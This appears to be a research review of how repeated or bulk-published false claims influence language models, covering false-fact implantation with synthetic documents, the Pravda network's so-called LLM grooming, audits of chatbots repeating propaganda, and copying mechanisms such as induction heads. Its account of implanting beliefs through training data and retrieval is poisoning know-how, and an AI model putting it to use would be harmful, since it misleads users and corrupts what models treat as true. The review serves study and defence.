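| Biographies of each person | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| One text | 9.7 |
| Five rewordings, sentences in the same order | 41 |
| One wording, sentences in five random orders | 70 |
| Five rewordings, each in a random order | 96.6 |

The model with one text per person was trained on each text 540 times and could recite it almost perfectly, but it could not answer "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" because it had not connected the company with the name. Allen-Zhu and Li showed this by training a simple classifier to predict the employer from the model's internal activity. The classifier was right 2% of the time after the name, and reached 100% only at the word just before the employer. The model had learned to predict the company from the whole sequence of birthday, birthplace,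 university and degree.

Shuffling the sentences breaks that sequence and leaves the name as the only reliable clue. After the model trained on the five shuffled rewordings, the classifier could identify the employer right after the name nearly every time. Shuffling one set of sentences helped more than rewording them without shuffling.

However, a falsehood that many websites copy word for word may still do harm. When the training data included questions and answers about half of the people from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the rest, even with only one text about each. The model also became much better at answering questions about people who had only one biography when the data included varied biographies of other people. Real training data contains many questions and answers and many varied texts about the same subject, so a model may be able to use even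 a claim that appears in only one form.

### Implanting false facts with synthetic documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) repeated false claims in varied forms to test whether developers can change what a model treats as true, an ability that could be useful for safety research. For each of 24 false claims, they described a world in which it was true and had another model turn the description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. Each set cost about $80 to generate. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B further on the documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

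Smaller sets of documents also worked. The researchers tried 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, and the model usually began to favor the false claim somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000, though blatant falsehoods required more.

Most of the tests measured whether a claim had become more than a memorized answer. To test the false claim that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. They told it that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that made the claim, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the claim for four turns. They used classifiers to check whether the model's internal activity for the claim resembled its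 activity for true statements.

| Type of claim | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Held up; the strictest classifier could not tell any of these from true facts |
| Earlier event | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held up; the strictest classifier missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held up, but the strictest classifier detected it |
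| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed under scrutiny |

The model trained on the gravity documents used the false law to solve physics problems, then identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. How probable a claim had seemed to the model beforehand predicted fairly well whether it would take hold. More reasoning did not help much. In a test with Qwen3-32B, the model changed sides partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. (A judge model scored most of these tests, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers, so the results describe only cases where the model clearly took a side.)

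A persuasive prompt also made the model use the false claims in its work, but the model often gave them up when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar gap. It trained a model to accept whatever facts its prompt listed, and compared it with 25 models that each learned one false fact from 10,000 documents. When a user pushed back over several turns, the model gave up the facts in its prompt more easily than the other models gave up the facts they had learned from documents. It can therefore be harder to talk a model out of a false claim it learned in training than one in its context window.

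These experiments used a much higher concentration of false documents than ordinary training would. Half of the documents supported a single false claim, and they came after the rest of the model's training. On the open web, the same documents would be a tiny fraction of the data and might compete with many accurate ones. The results show what targeted training can do, but they can't reliably be used to estimate how many pages a network of false websites would have to publish.

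### Evidence or mere repetition?

A claim's frequency in training data is often good evidence of its truth. Thousands of people have written that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, many of them with good reason to know, and hardly anyone has written that London is. A model that can learn about the world only from its training data would do badly if it ignored this. Frequency stops being good evidence when the texts repeating a claim share an origin, but the training objective does not distinguish such texts from independent ones.

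The documents in Slocum and colleagues' experiment all came from the same source, but they did more than repeat a claim. The ones about a false theory of financial markets, for example, cited an invented analysis of 14 million trades and invented brain scans. A person who accepted the theory after reading them would have been misled by fabricated evidence, which is different from the illusory truth effect.

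In a variation closer to pure repetition, the researchers kept the amount of training fixed but used fewer documents and showed each one more often. For plausible claims, this worked about as well as 40,000 different documents. For one blatant falsehood, the model sided with the claim in 50% of its answers after training on 2,000 documents repeated 20 times, compared with 80% after 40,000 different documents. Since 2,000 documents shown once were usually barely enough to have an effect, much of the effect must have come from the repeats, even though they contained nothing new.

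Even so, the repeats may only have helped the model learn what the documents claimed. People can remember a claim and reject it, so an experiment has to separate remembering from believing before a change in answers can count as a change in credence. Slocum and colleagues came close to doing this by putting a disclaimer at the top of every document saying it was false. The disclaimer reduced the effect only for blatant falsehoods, although the model easily recognized it when asked. In people, signs that a particular statement is false remove the illusory truth effect on average.

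But when the model was trained on conversations that instructed it to *pretend* the claims were true, it went back to accurate answers once the instructions were gone. A model can thus learn a false claim without asserting it by default, but ordinary training doesn't instruct it to separate learning a claim from asserting it.

The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in Slocum and colleagues' documents made no difference either. This is compatible with the preference for newspapers that Li and colleagues found, because their model had to choose between two conflicting versions in its new training data, while Slocum and colleagues' documents all agreed.

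### Removing duplicates before training

Developers can reduce the influence of copied claims by deleting duplicates from the training data. Software finds exact copies by comparing a short code computed from each document, and near-copies by looking for long stretches of shared text. The repeated-document experiment suggests that deduplication should help, because a model that adopts a plausible falsehood after many passes through a small set of documents may not adopt it after one. This is an inference, because Slocum and colleagues did not test deduplication, and their copies came from repeated passes over the data rather than from different websites.

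Reworded copies of a claim are harder to detect, and the standard detector that Metales and colleagues tried missed them. If Allen-Zhu and Li's results carry over to large models, the reworded copies left in the training data are also the ones that make a claim easiest to retrieve. Krestnikov also warns that coordinated errors could pass filters designed to keep training data diverse.

Developers may add to the problem by rewording training documents. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend using a small model to reword rare but important documents before training, so that the facts in them become usable. The rewording does not depend on whether a claim is true, so the method would make a false claim just as easy to retrieve, and anyone who uses it should check the claims first.

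Deduplication can also make a false claim more common in the training data than the accurate one. If 500 newspapers print the same accurate agency report and 50 websites publish a false version in 50 different wordings, the accurate version initially outnumbers the false one ten to one. After deduplication removes the exact copies, one accurate report remains alongside 50 false ones.

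## Websites that publish the same false claims in bulk

The best-known attempt to spread false claims by publishing them in bulk is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that copy and translate the same stories. (The network is separate from the older site Pravda.ru.) Chatbots sometimes repeat the network's claims, with estimates ranging from 5% to about a third of answers. None of the audits behind these estimates shows that chatbots repeat the claims because of the number of copies.

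### What the Pravda network publishes

The first public description was *Portal Kombat* (2024), by VIGINUM, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation. The agency found 193 connected sites. Five of them, "pravda" sites aimed at Western countries, published 152,464 articles in less than three months of 2023. Software copied all of the sites' text from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, then translated it. The translation was so poor that one French article called the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, "The Column".

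The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, reported in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) that the network had 182 web addresses leading to 97 distinct sites by February 2025. The nonprofit also produced the most quoted figure about the network, 3.6 million articles a year, by extrapolating from ten randomly chosen sites, which published an average of 213 articles each in 48 hours. One Serbian-language site published more than half of the sample's articles, and without it the same calculation would give about 2 million a year. But the sample did not include the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. The true number could therefore be much lower or higher. The figure also counts a story again each time it appears on another site, which happens often.

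### The case for "LLM grooming"

Hardly anyone reads these sites. The site aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, which lasted 29 seconds on average, and half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites have no search function, and scrolling sometimes fails. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the intended audience is probably software, including the crawlers that collect text for search engines and for training language models. It called the tactic "LLM grooming".

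The evidence for this intention is indirect. The researchers point out that the network started a few months after ChatGPT's release, but VIGINUM had found related sites from April 2022 that copied text in the same way. *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* mentions a rival view that the network exists to make Russia look influential to Western observers. The American Sunlight Project itself lists two other possible motives, which are to saturate the internet and to produce the illusory truth effect in people who see the same story in several places.

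Publishing false claims in bulk might be more effective when the claims are reworded. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, *AI-Paraphrasing Increases Perceptions of Social Consensus & Belief in False Information* found that AI-reworded propaganda made false claims seem more widely accepted and raised belief in them among Republicans. Verbatim copies were less persuasive.

Other Russian operators do plan to influence chatbots. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation of 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under Western sanctions. One plan called for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany to promote chosen narratives in search results and AI systems. The documents show what the agency wanted to do but not whether it would work.

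### NewsGuard's audit of ten chatbots

*A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (NewsGuard, 2025) was the first attempt to measure the network's effect. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, on 15 false claims that Pravda sites had spread. For each claim, it gave every chatbot a neutral question, a prompt that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt meant to obtain misinformation, which sometimes included instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards.

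Analysts classed 48% of the 450 answers as debunks, which refuted the claim, and 18% as non-responses, in which the chatbot, for example, said it lacked context. The other 151 answers (34%) repeated the claim, which counted as misinformation even if the chatbot added a caveat urging caution.

Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to Pravda articles containing false claims, and some of those answers refuted the claim. At least 95 of the 151 answers containing misinformation therefore showed no link to the network, although two of the chatbots never show their sources. The claims also circulated on Russian state media and elsewhere, so a chatbot could have got them from sources other than Pravda. NewsGuard wrote that 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems", but the chatbots it tested had cited only 92 articles.

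### Data voids

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 prompts on April 22, 2025, seven weeks after NewsGuard published its audit. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, three concerned claims that major news outlets had widely debunked, and five concerned details that appeared only in Pravda stories. The researchers ran every prompt on each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) confirmed a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site, but only four did both.

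The researchers attribute the links to data voids, topics on which few reliable pages exist. A search on such a topic may return only the Pravda page. Consistent with this explanation, 14 links appeared among the 160 answers to NewsGuard's prompts, 20 among the 160 answers about obscure details, and none among the 96 answers about widely debunked claims.

The explanation fits the links better than it fits the false answers. Of the 21 false answers, 17 did not link to Pravda and 14 came from Gemini, while nearly all the links came from Copilot. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the chatbots made the false answers up, since several chatbots were unlikely to invent the same falsehood. But the researchers had built the prompts from the false claims, so chatbots that accepted the premise of a question would also have agreed with one another.

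A data void and deliberate manipulation can also occur together, as someone can publish false claims on subjects nobody else has written about. The researchers acknowledge this but consider it unlikely here, because the network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject.

### Why one audit found 34% and the other 5%

Differences in scoring explain part of the gap. NewsGuard counted an answer that repeated a claim but advised caution as misinformation, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. NewsGuard's published rules class answers that flagged a claim as disinformation as debunks, so Alyukov and colleagues go too far in criticizing NewsGuard for counting them as misinformation.

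The prompts probably mattered more. A third of NewsGuard's prompts tried to get around safeguards and obtain misinformation. These produced 150 answers, so in principle they could account for all but one of the 151 failures. NewsGuard did not publish results by type of prompt, but its examples include ten false answers to ordinary-looking questions, so the attempts to obtain misinformation cannot explain every failure. One of those questions was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" (Ukraine's president had not banned Donald Trump's app, which was never available there.)

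The effect of the choice of topics is harder to assess because the smaller study included three widely debunked claims, which should have lowered its rate, and five obscure ones, which should have raised it.

The audits also covered different chatbots at different times. NewsGuard tested several smaller services, such as Inflection's Pi and You.com, and the companies had seven weeks to react before the second study. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that chatbots failed to counter Pravda claims 24% of the time, counting non-responses as failures, compared with 52% in March. Some of that improvement may be real, but the two audits may not have used equally difficult claims.

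### Audits from 2026

Four later audits tested newer systems. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard that used one neutral and one leading question about each claim and made no attempt to defeat safeguards. Miller's *AI Manipulation* reports on a study by the think tank Demos of material from a single sanctioned Russian outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) is limited to topics with little or no mainstream coverage. By far the largest audit, described in Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), used 6,000 questions that software generated from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine.

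| Audit | Answers | Subject | Main failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | 450 | 15 claims on Pravda sites | 34% repeated the claim, with or without a caveat |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 416 | Pravda claims, in 13 prompts | 5% confirmed the claim |
| NPR, 2026 | 180 | 15 claims from Russia, China and Iran | About 25% did not clearly debunk the claim |
| Miller, 2026 | 3,000 | Claims from one Russian outlet | About 17% supported or amplified the claim |
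| GDI, 2026 | 256 | Claims in data voids | 20% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 34% (Mistral Large) presented the claim as true |
| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Kremlin propaganda and Ukraine news | Under 10% agreed with propaganda when asked about it |

The rate in the last row fell further for ordinary questions about Ukraine. Greene and Shapiro say that earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they were small. A small sample makes an estimate less precise but doesn't bias it upward. The choice of questions can bias it upward, and in the abstract of their paper, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), Greene and Shapiro also criticize earlier audits for not explaining how the questions were written.

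Mistral's 34% failure rate suggests that data voids remain a weakness. But GDI asked no matching questions about well-covered topics, so its figures cannot show how many of the failures the voids caused.

In one of its examples, Claude Sonnet 5 treated repeated reports the right way. Asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, the model found several reports of a takeover, but pointed out that they all came from Russian state media quoting the Defense Ministry and that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral Large answered the same question eight times, and its answers ranged from finding no evidence of a takeover to presenting it as settled fact.

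In NPR's experiment, chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that search engines place above those results left them unchallenged most often.

### Three ways a false claim can reach an answer

A false claim can enter a model through its training data if a crawler saves pages that repeat it and those pages survive the developer's filtering. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, looked for Pravda pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports about 40,000 English-language pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. A single release of the archive contains about 2 billion pages. Even if each Pravda page promoted one of the 207 false claims that NewsGuard has found on the network, there would be fewer than 200 pages per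 claim on average. Slocum and colleagues usually needed thousands of documents to implant a false fact, even with far more concentrated training data.

The number of archived pages does not reliably predict what a model learns. DFRLab gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model continued it almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times. It had also saved nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation, Reliable Russian News, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them.

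Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the test could not measure the network's own effect. Reciting an article also does not show that the model accepts its claims.

A chatbot's search can also return pages from several Pravda addresses, which puts the same claim in the context window several times, apparently from different sources. One chatbot in NewsGuard's audit cited three articles from the network for the false story about Truth Social. In laboratory tests, models often favored a claim repeated in this way over one from a more credible source. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia articles and user-written notes on X have also cited the network, which could make a copied claim look independently confirmed.

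It is less clear how often crowding happens. VIGINUM found that the French site was not among the first results for broad searches such as "France Ukraine", but it did reach the top of Google for narrow searches, where there is less competition.

Finally, a single page can fill a data void, where little else has been published on a subject. If only the network's page answers a question, the model may rely on it regardless of how many copies the network published. Publishing in bulk still helps the network, because sites that copy everything cover a wider variety of stories and are more likely to have a page on any given obscure subject.

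### How an audit could tell them apart

To detect an effect of training, an auditor would ask the questions with search turned off and compare models whose training data ended before a claim first appeared with models whose data ended after. A model that accepts a claim from after its cutoff cannot have learned it in training. It may be agreeing with the question, and the auditor could measure that tendency by asking about invented, unpublished claims.

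To distinguish crowding from a data void, the auditor would save the pages that the chatbot retrieved and run the same model on edited versions of them. The auditor would give the model either one or five copies of each false claim, with and without a reliable page that contradicts it. If one copy alone misleads the model as often as five do, repetition is not the cause. Repetition is the cause if the model follows the reliable page when given one copy of the claim but not when given five.

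Published audits mostly record only the answer and its links, which is not enough for either comparison. In a working paper described by NPR, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found more inaccurate answers when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Crowding and data voids would explain this result equally well. GDI came closer to an experiment by blocking 191 sites from Claude's searches. Pages from these sites appeared in the searches for 30 of 34 answers without the block and for only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed (10 and 13 of 34), perhaps because other sites carried the same claims, though the sample is too small to tell.

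### What the companies say they do

Most companies describe general safeguards. OpenAI referred NPR to its rules for model behavior, which call for evidence from reliable sources. Anthropic said it designs Claude to note when claims are disputed or sources conflict. Meta said its protections range from filtering training data to safety training. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that, in response to the Demos study, OpenAI said it also works to detect covert influence campaigns, and Mistral said it keeps improving its methods for detecting and preventing disinformation. None of these statements mentions checking whether several sources copied one another.

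Google objected that NPR's questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links. It has since updated some of its answers, and Microsoft's Bing no longer shows AI summaries for the failed questions that NPR sent Microsoft. DuckDuckGo said it continuously fixes answers that users flag. These corrections help the next person who asks the same question, but an auditor who reuses old questions will overestimate how much the systems have improved overall.

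Search tools can block the network's addresses, but the network keeps adding new ones, and the original Russian sources remain available. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and then cited the network's posts on the Russian social network VK instead. Alyukov and colleagues still found Copilot linking to Pravda sites in late April, so the change cannot have been complete. Blocking addresses also doesn't affect text that a model has already learned, which DFRLab says only full retraining can fix. DFRLab recommends that developers filter such pages out of public archives before training.

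To address data voids, Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines warn users and chatbots when reliable results are scarce. They also want search companies to work with news organizations to fill these voids in advance. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles in the training data may greatly improve models' answers, which gives publishers a reason to correct even falsehoods that few people have read.

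## Why repetition moves a model, and how far the effect resembles the human one

Laboratory experiments have shown that extra copies of a claim can by themselves change a model's answer, but audits have not shown whether the number of copies is why chatbots repeat false claims. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but none fits all the results. Circuits that copy earlier text probably account for much of the effect when the answer is a word from the prompt, but they don't explain why some models also rate a repeated statement as truer.

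### When a second report should persuade

Suppose a claim has a 30% chance of being true, and a source is three times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. The first report multiplies the odds by 3:

(0.30 / 0.70) × 3 = 1.29, or a probability of 56%.

An independent second report raises this to 79%, while a copy of the first leaves it at 56%.

Readers often can't tell a copy from a separate report. Suppose each source, working independently, would report a claim 60% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false, and there is an even chance that the second source simply copies the first. After the first report, the chance of a matching second one is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the claim is true, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. The second report therefore multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.6, which should raise the confidence of a reader who was at 56% after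 the first report to 63%. An increase to 79% would be justified only if the second source were certain to be independent. If the two reports match word for word, the second is much more likely to be a copy, so the reader's confidence should hardly change.

### The illusion of consensus in people

People also give copies too much weight. When many reports repeat one source, they can create an impression of wide agreement, which psychologists call the "illusion of consensus". *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 45 blogs that denied climate science, 80% of which cited a single blog about polar bears.

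In 2019, Yousif, Aboody and Keil had people read news articles supporting a claim, for instance that a new tax policy would help the economy. People's confidence in the claim rose whether the articles cited different experts or the same one. A later study found a small average preference for independent experts, but only 23% of participants showed it consistently.

Those experiments used only a few reports, so Connor Desai and colleagues used more. Their participants first saw two mock social media posts, one citing an expert in favor of genetically modified crops and the other an expert against them. Nine more posts in favor followed in three batches, each from a different news outlet. For one group, every post cited a new expert. For the other, all nine cited the expert from the first favorable post. After the first batch, confidence had risen about equally in both groups. After that, it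 kept rising only in the group that saw new experts. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, had the same result.

The equal rise after the first batch looks like a mistake, because one group had learned only that the same person still held the same view. Some participants may have reasoned that an expert quoted by several outlets must be good, which is a reason people gave in earlier studies. The later leveling off shows that people can discount copies once the pattern becomes obvious. But the researchers excluded about a tenth of participants, mostly people who misremembered the experts' names or the number of posts, so those who remained were probably better than average at noticing the repetition.

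Some recent models distinguish copies from new evidence at least this clearly. In the scenarios of Zhang and colleagues, a repeated report hardly changed GPT-5.4's choices, while a report based on a separate record changed most of them. However, their prompts stated which record each report relied on, whereas the people had to notice the repeated name themselves.

### How induction heads copy text

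Each layer of a language model runs many attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Some heads work together to continue text that has appeared before. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) give the example of a prompt that contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat". These heads then make the model more likely to continue with "sat on the mat".

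Suppose a prompt says that giraffe gestation "lasts 300 days" and ends with a sentence that breaks off at "lasts". The circuit works in two steps, which *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes in general form:

1. In an early layer, one head adds to each token some information about the token before it. The token "300" now carries a trace of "lasts".
2. When the model reaches the final "lasts", a head in a later layer (the induction head) matches it with that trace and raises the probability of "300".

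The circuit needs two layers because "300" and the final "lasts" have nothing in common until the first step links them.

If the prompt contains three copies of the sentence with 300 and one with 425, the induction head attends to four matches. If each match gets equal weight, three quarters of the attention goes to 300. The weights also depend on position and other text, but this simplified case shows how a model could favor the more frequent answer without representing sources or evidence.

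There is good evidence that small models use this circuit. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment on three models predicting artificial sequences. Switching off their induction heads reduced the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance and made the one with 3 billion much less accurate. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

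*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measures how far each attention head departs from its average behavior, first on natural text and then on repeated text. Four induction heads showed the largest increases in the network. This confirms that repetition activates them, but the test included no questions, so it can't show that they change a model's answers about facts.

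Large models probably copy in a more complicated way, since the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the mechanism becomes more complex as models gain layers. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites an experiment that removed heads one by one, starting with those that seemed least involved in copying. The model's ability to copy declined from the first removals, which suggests that nearly all heads contribute. Other components may then strengthen the signal. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes "repetition neurons" that often act after the induction heads and amplify their output.

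### A sentence that becomes likelier each time

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) investigated why models sometimes get stuck repeating the same sentence. They measured how the number of copies of a sentence already in the text affects the probability that the model will write it again. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, then gave it 1,000 sentences from each of three sources (books, Wikipedia and random strings of words), repeating each sentence 100 times.

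A model gives "oranges" a higher probability after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone. A single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens, and further copies raised the probabilities almost steadily until they leveled off. Even random strings showed the effect, so it does not require the sentence to be meaningful, let alone true. When a model writes its own text, each repeat makes the next more likely, which produces a loop.

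The ceiling fits the limit that Hu and colleagues later derived for repeated assertions. The rise resembles processing fluency, since a sentence the model has already read becomes easier to predict, much as a familiar sentence becomes easier for a person to read. But the experiment measured only the probability of the text, so it did not test the second step of the fluency account, in which people take ease as a sign of truth.

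One of its findings suggests that truth ratings don't simply follow that probability. Sentences that were likely from the start gained probability faster than unlikely ones. If the same process drove truth ratings, credible statements should generally gain more than doubtful ones, but Bouleimen and colleagues found the opposite in Gemma, Qwen and Llama. The comparison is loose, because a true statement can be an unlikely sequence of words. A better test would measure both the probability and the truth rating of the same statements after each repetition.

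### Words that become likelier without a matching phrase

Induction heads need a phrase to match, but a model can also favor a word just because it appeared earlier in the context. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call this contextual entrainment. They found that placing the single word "Asia" before "Greece is located on the continent of" made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to answer "Asia". Across five models, words from the context often became 10 to 100 times as likely as before, although most remained improbable. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, so the effect depends on meaning as well as on whether a word has appeared.

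The effect of meaning changes with model size. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) compared seven models of the same family, with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They measured how much a word's logit (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities) rose after the word appeared in the prompt. A rise of x multiplies the word's odds by eˣ relative to a word whose logit is unchanged.

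| Text before the question | Rise in smallest model | Rise in largest model |
|---|---|---|
| A false answer, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| A random word, such as "Calculator" | 0.82 | 1.97 |

The false answer's advantage fell from a factor of about 16,000 to 10, while the random word's rose from about 2 to 7. Kukreja and colleagues propose that larger models copy more readily but are also better at filtering out statements that conflict with what they know. The same trends appeared in the Pythia family.

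These experiments used one copy of the text, but a second copy can overcome the filtering. When Fouilhé and colleagues stated a false capital twice, Pythia models of every size preferred it in at least 85% of cases.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested whether specific attention heads cause the effect. On average across six models, a sentence in the prompt made its own tokens about 7.5 times as likely to appear in the answer. Switching off a chosen 2% to 4% of the heads reduced this to about 3 times, while switching off random heads changed almost nothing. Switching off the chosen heads also raised the share of correct answers from 60.7% to 64.5% when the prompt contained a distracting sentence, but lowered it by 2.3 points when there was none. The distracting sentences were true statements about something else, such as "Paris is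 part of France" before a question about Tokyo, so the result doesn't show that switching off these heads protects a model from a repeated falsehood.

Models also have attention heads that work against copying. Earlier research suggested that some of them specifically suppress false statements, but *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) found that these heads suppress statements from the prompt whether they are true or false.

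### What happens inside a model when documents conflict

Whether a model copies a repeated claim depends partly on what the prompt asks for. In *How Does an LLM Process Conflicting Information In-Context?*, Naranjo Coronel, Demircan and Schulz (2025) gave a Llama model with a billion parameters the sentences "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Berlin". After the line "Now I will give the correct answer", the model completed a third such sentence with Paris. When the line introduced the incorrect answer instead, the model chose Berlin. Both cities had followed the same words, so matching alone could not have decided between them. The experiment used only two sets of facts, but it shows that even a model this small can keep both answers available and choose according to the instruction.

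To measure how clearly larger models register a conflict, Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish conflicting documents from consistent ones by the models' internal activity. For most types of conflict, the classifier scored above 0.85 in the middle and later layers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Compared with the average of the activity each document produced alone, the activity produced by all the documents together leaned toward the first document in every layer. Shifting the combined activity back toward the average raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 27.5% to 35.4% on questions involving misinformation, and from 19.5% to 38.7% on questions where facts had changed over time.

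Yang and colleagues did not vary the number of copies, but their method could show whether repetition shifts the model's activity in the same way as position does. To serve as a remedy for repetition bias, the method would have to count each distinct document only once. Otherwise, if three of four documents were copies, the average would lie three quarters of the way toward the copied claim, and shifting the activity toward that average could make the bias worse.

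### Witnesses, imitation and the form of the question

A model might also use repetition as a sign of agreement. If it treats every copy as a separate source, it makes the same mistake as people who experience the illusion of consensus. Schuster and colleagues found that one user's repeated table moved models almost as much as two users' separate tables, which is evidence against the idea that models count names. A model that treated each table as a separate source, whatever name it carried, would produce the same result as one that copied text, so behavior alone can't distinguish the two.

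Models may instead imitate people. Human writing reflects how people respond to repetition, and a model trained to predict that writing could learn the same responses. A second experiment by Griffin and colleagues provides some support. They used GPT-3 to simulate a study of 7,286 people in 15 countries. Its responses reproduced the finding that news was less persuasive when the text blamed immigrants, which had surprised the original researchers. They did not reproduce the finding that people's sense of being worse off than others changed how they responded. The human results were already public, so they may have been in GPT-3's training data.

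Imitation could explain why Gemma's ratings rose when it played a social media user, but GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not rise when it played the same role. A human habit of repeating sentences also cannot explain the loops that Xu and colleagues studied, because only about 0.02% of sentences in the Wikipedia text they used repeated the one before.

Finally, a prompt that forces a choice can turn a slight preference into a different answer. Schuster and colleagues checked for this in the models' source preferences by adding the option "Can't be answered". Eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10% when the tables had no sources, and the overall ranking of sources remained. They did not repeat the check with duplicated tables. Metales and colleagues found that the option "unsure" greatly changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, so the form of the question matters for some models. Forced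 choice cannot explain the higher ratings in GPT-3 and Gemma, because those models rated each statement separately on a scale.

Asking a model why it changed its answer is unlikely to establish the reason. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document had influenced it most, then removed the documents one at a time to check its answer. The model was right on 26% of questions, compared with about 11% expected from guessing among about nine documents per question.

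### Checking the predictions

The explanations make different predictions, which the table states in their simplest form.

| Explanation | Paraphrases | Named sources | Ratings other than truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying earlier text | Weaker than exact copies, unless they keep the answer word | Little difference | No direct effect on any rating |
| Counting separate witnesses | At least as strong as exact copies | New names add more than a repeated name | Little change |
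| Imitating human raters | About as strong as exact copies | An unreliable source removes the effect | Little change |
| Forced choice | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | No effect on any rating given separately |

The results for paraphrases suggest that word-for-word copying is not the only cause. Naphade's rewordings changed yes-or-no answers, which a model could not have copied from the passages. The experiments by Metales and colleagues allow a rough comparison between rewordings and exact copies, since both came with a note about their common origin. phi4 accepted 99% of false claims after three rewordings and 82% after three exact copies, while Llama-3.2-3B accepted 57% after rewordings and 74% after exact copies. Liu and Chu conclude that smaller models respond more to the exact words in a prompt and larger models more to its meaning, which may help explain such differences.

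When claims come from named sources, the reason repetition moves a model depends on the model and the task. The 13 models in Schuster and colleagues' experiment mostly behaved as expected if repetition works through copying. In the true-or-false test by Metales and colleagues, copies persuaded Llama-3.2-3B only when they came from different outlets, so it behaved more like a model that counts sources. Most of the newer models that Zhang and colleagues tested went further and gave weight to separate records rather than separate speakers.

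Ratings of qualities other than truth support several explanations. In GPT-3, repetition raised only the truth ratings, which fits either the witness explanation or the imitation explanation. Gemma and Qwen also rated repeated statements as more important. This could still be an inference, since a post that appears in five feeds may well concern something many people consider important. Gemma's sentiment ratings also rose, by 0.7 points. Repetition gives less reason to infer that a statement is cheerful, so a general response to familiarity explains this rise better. Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that the effect is "not reducible to a single mechanism", and evidence from other experiments supports this.

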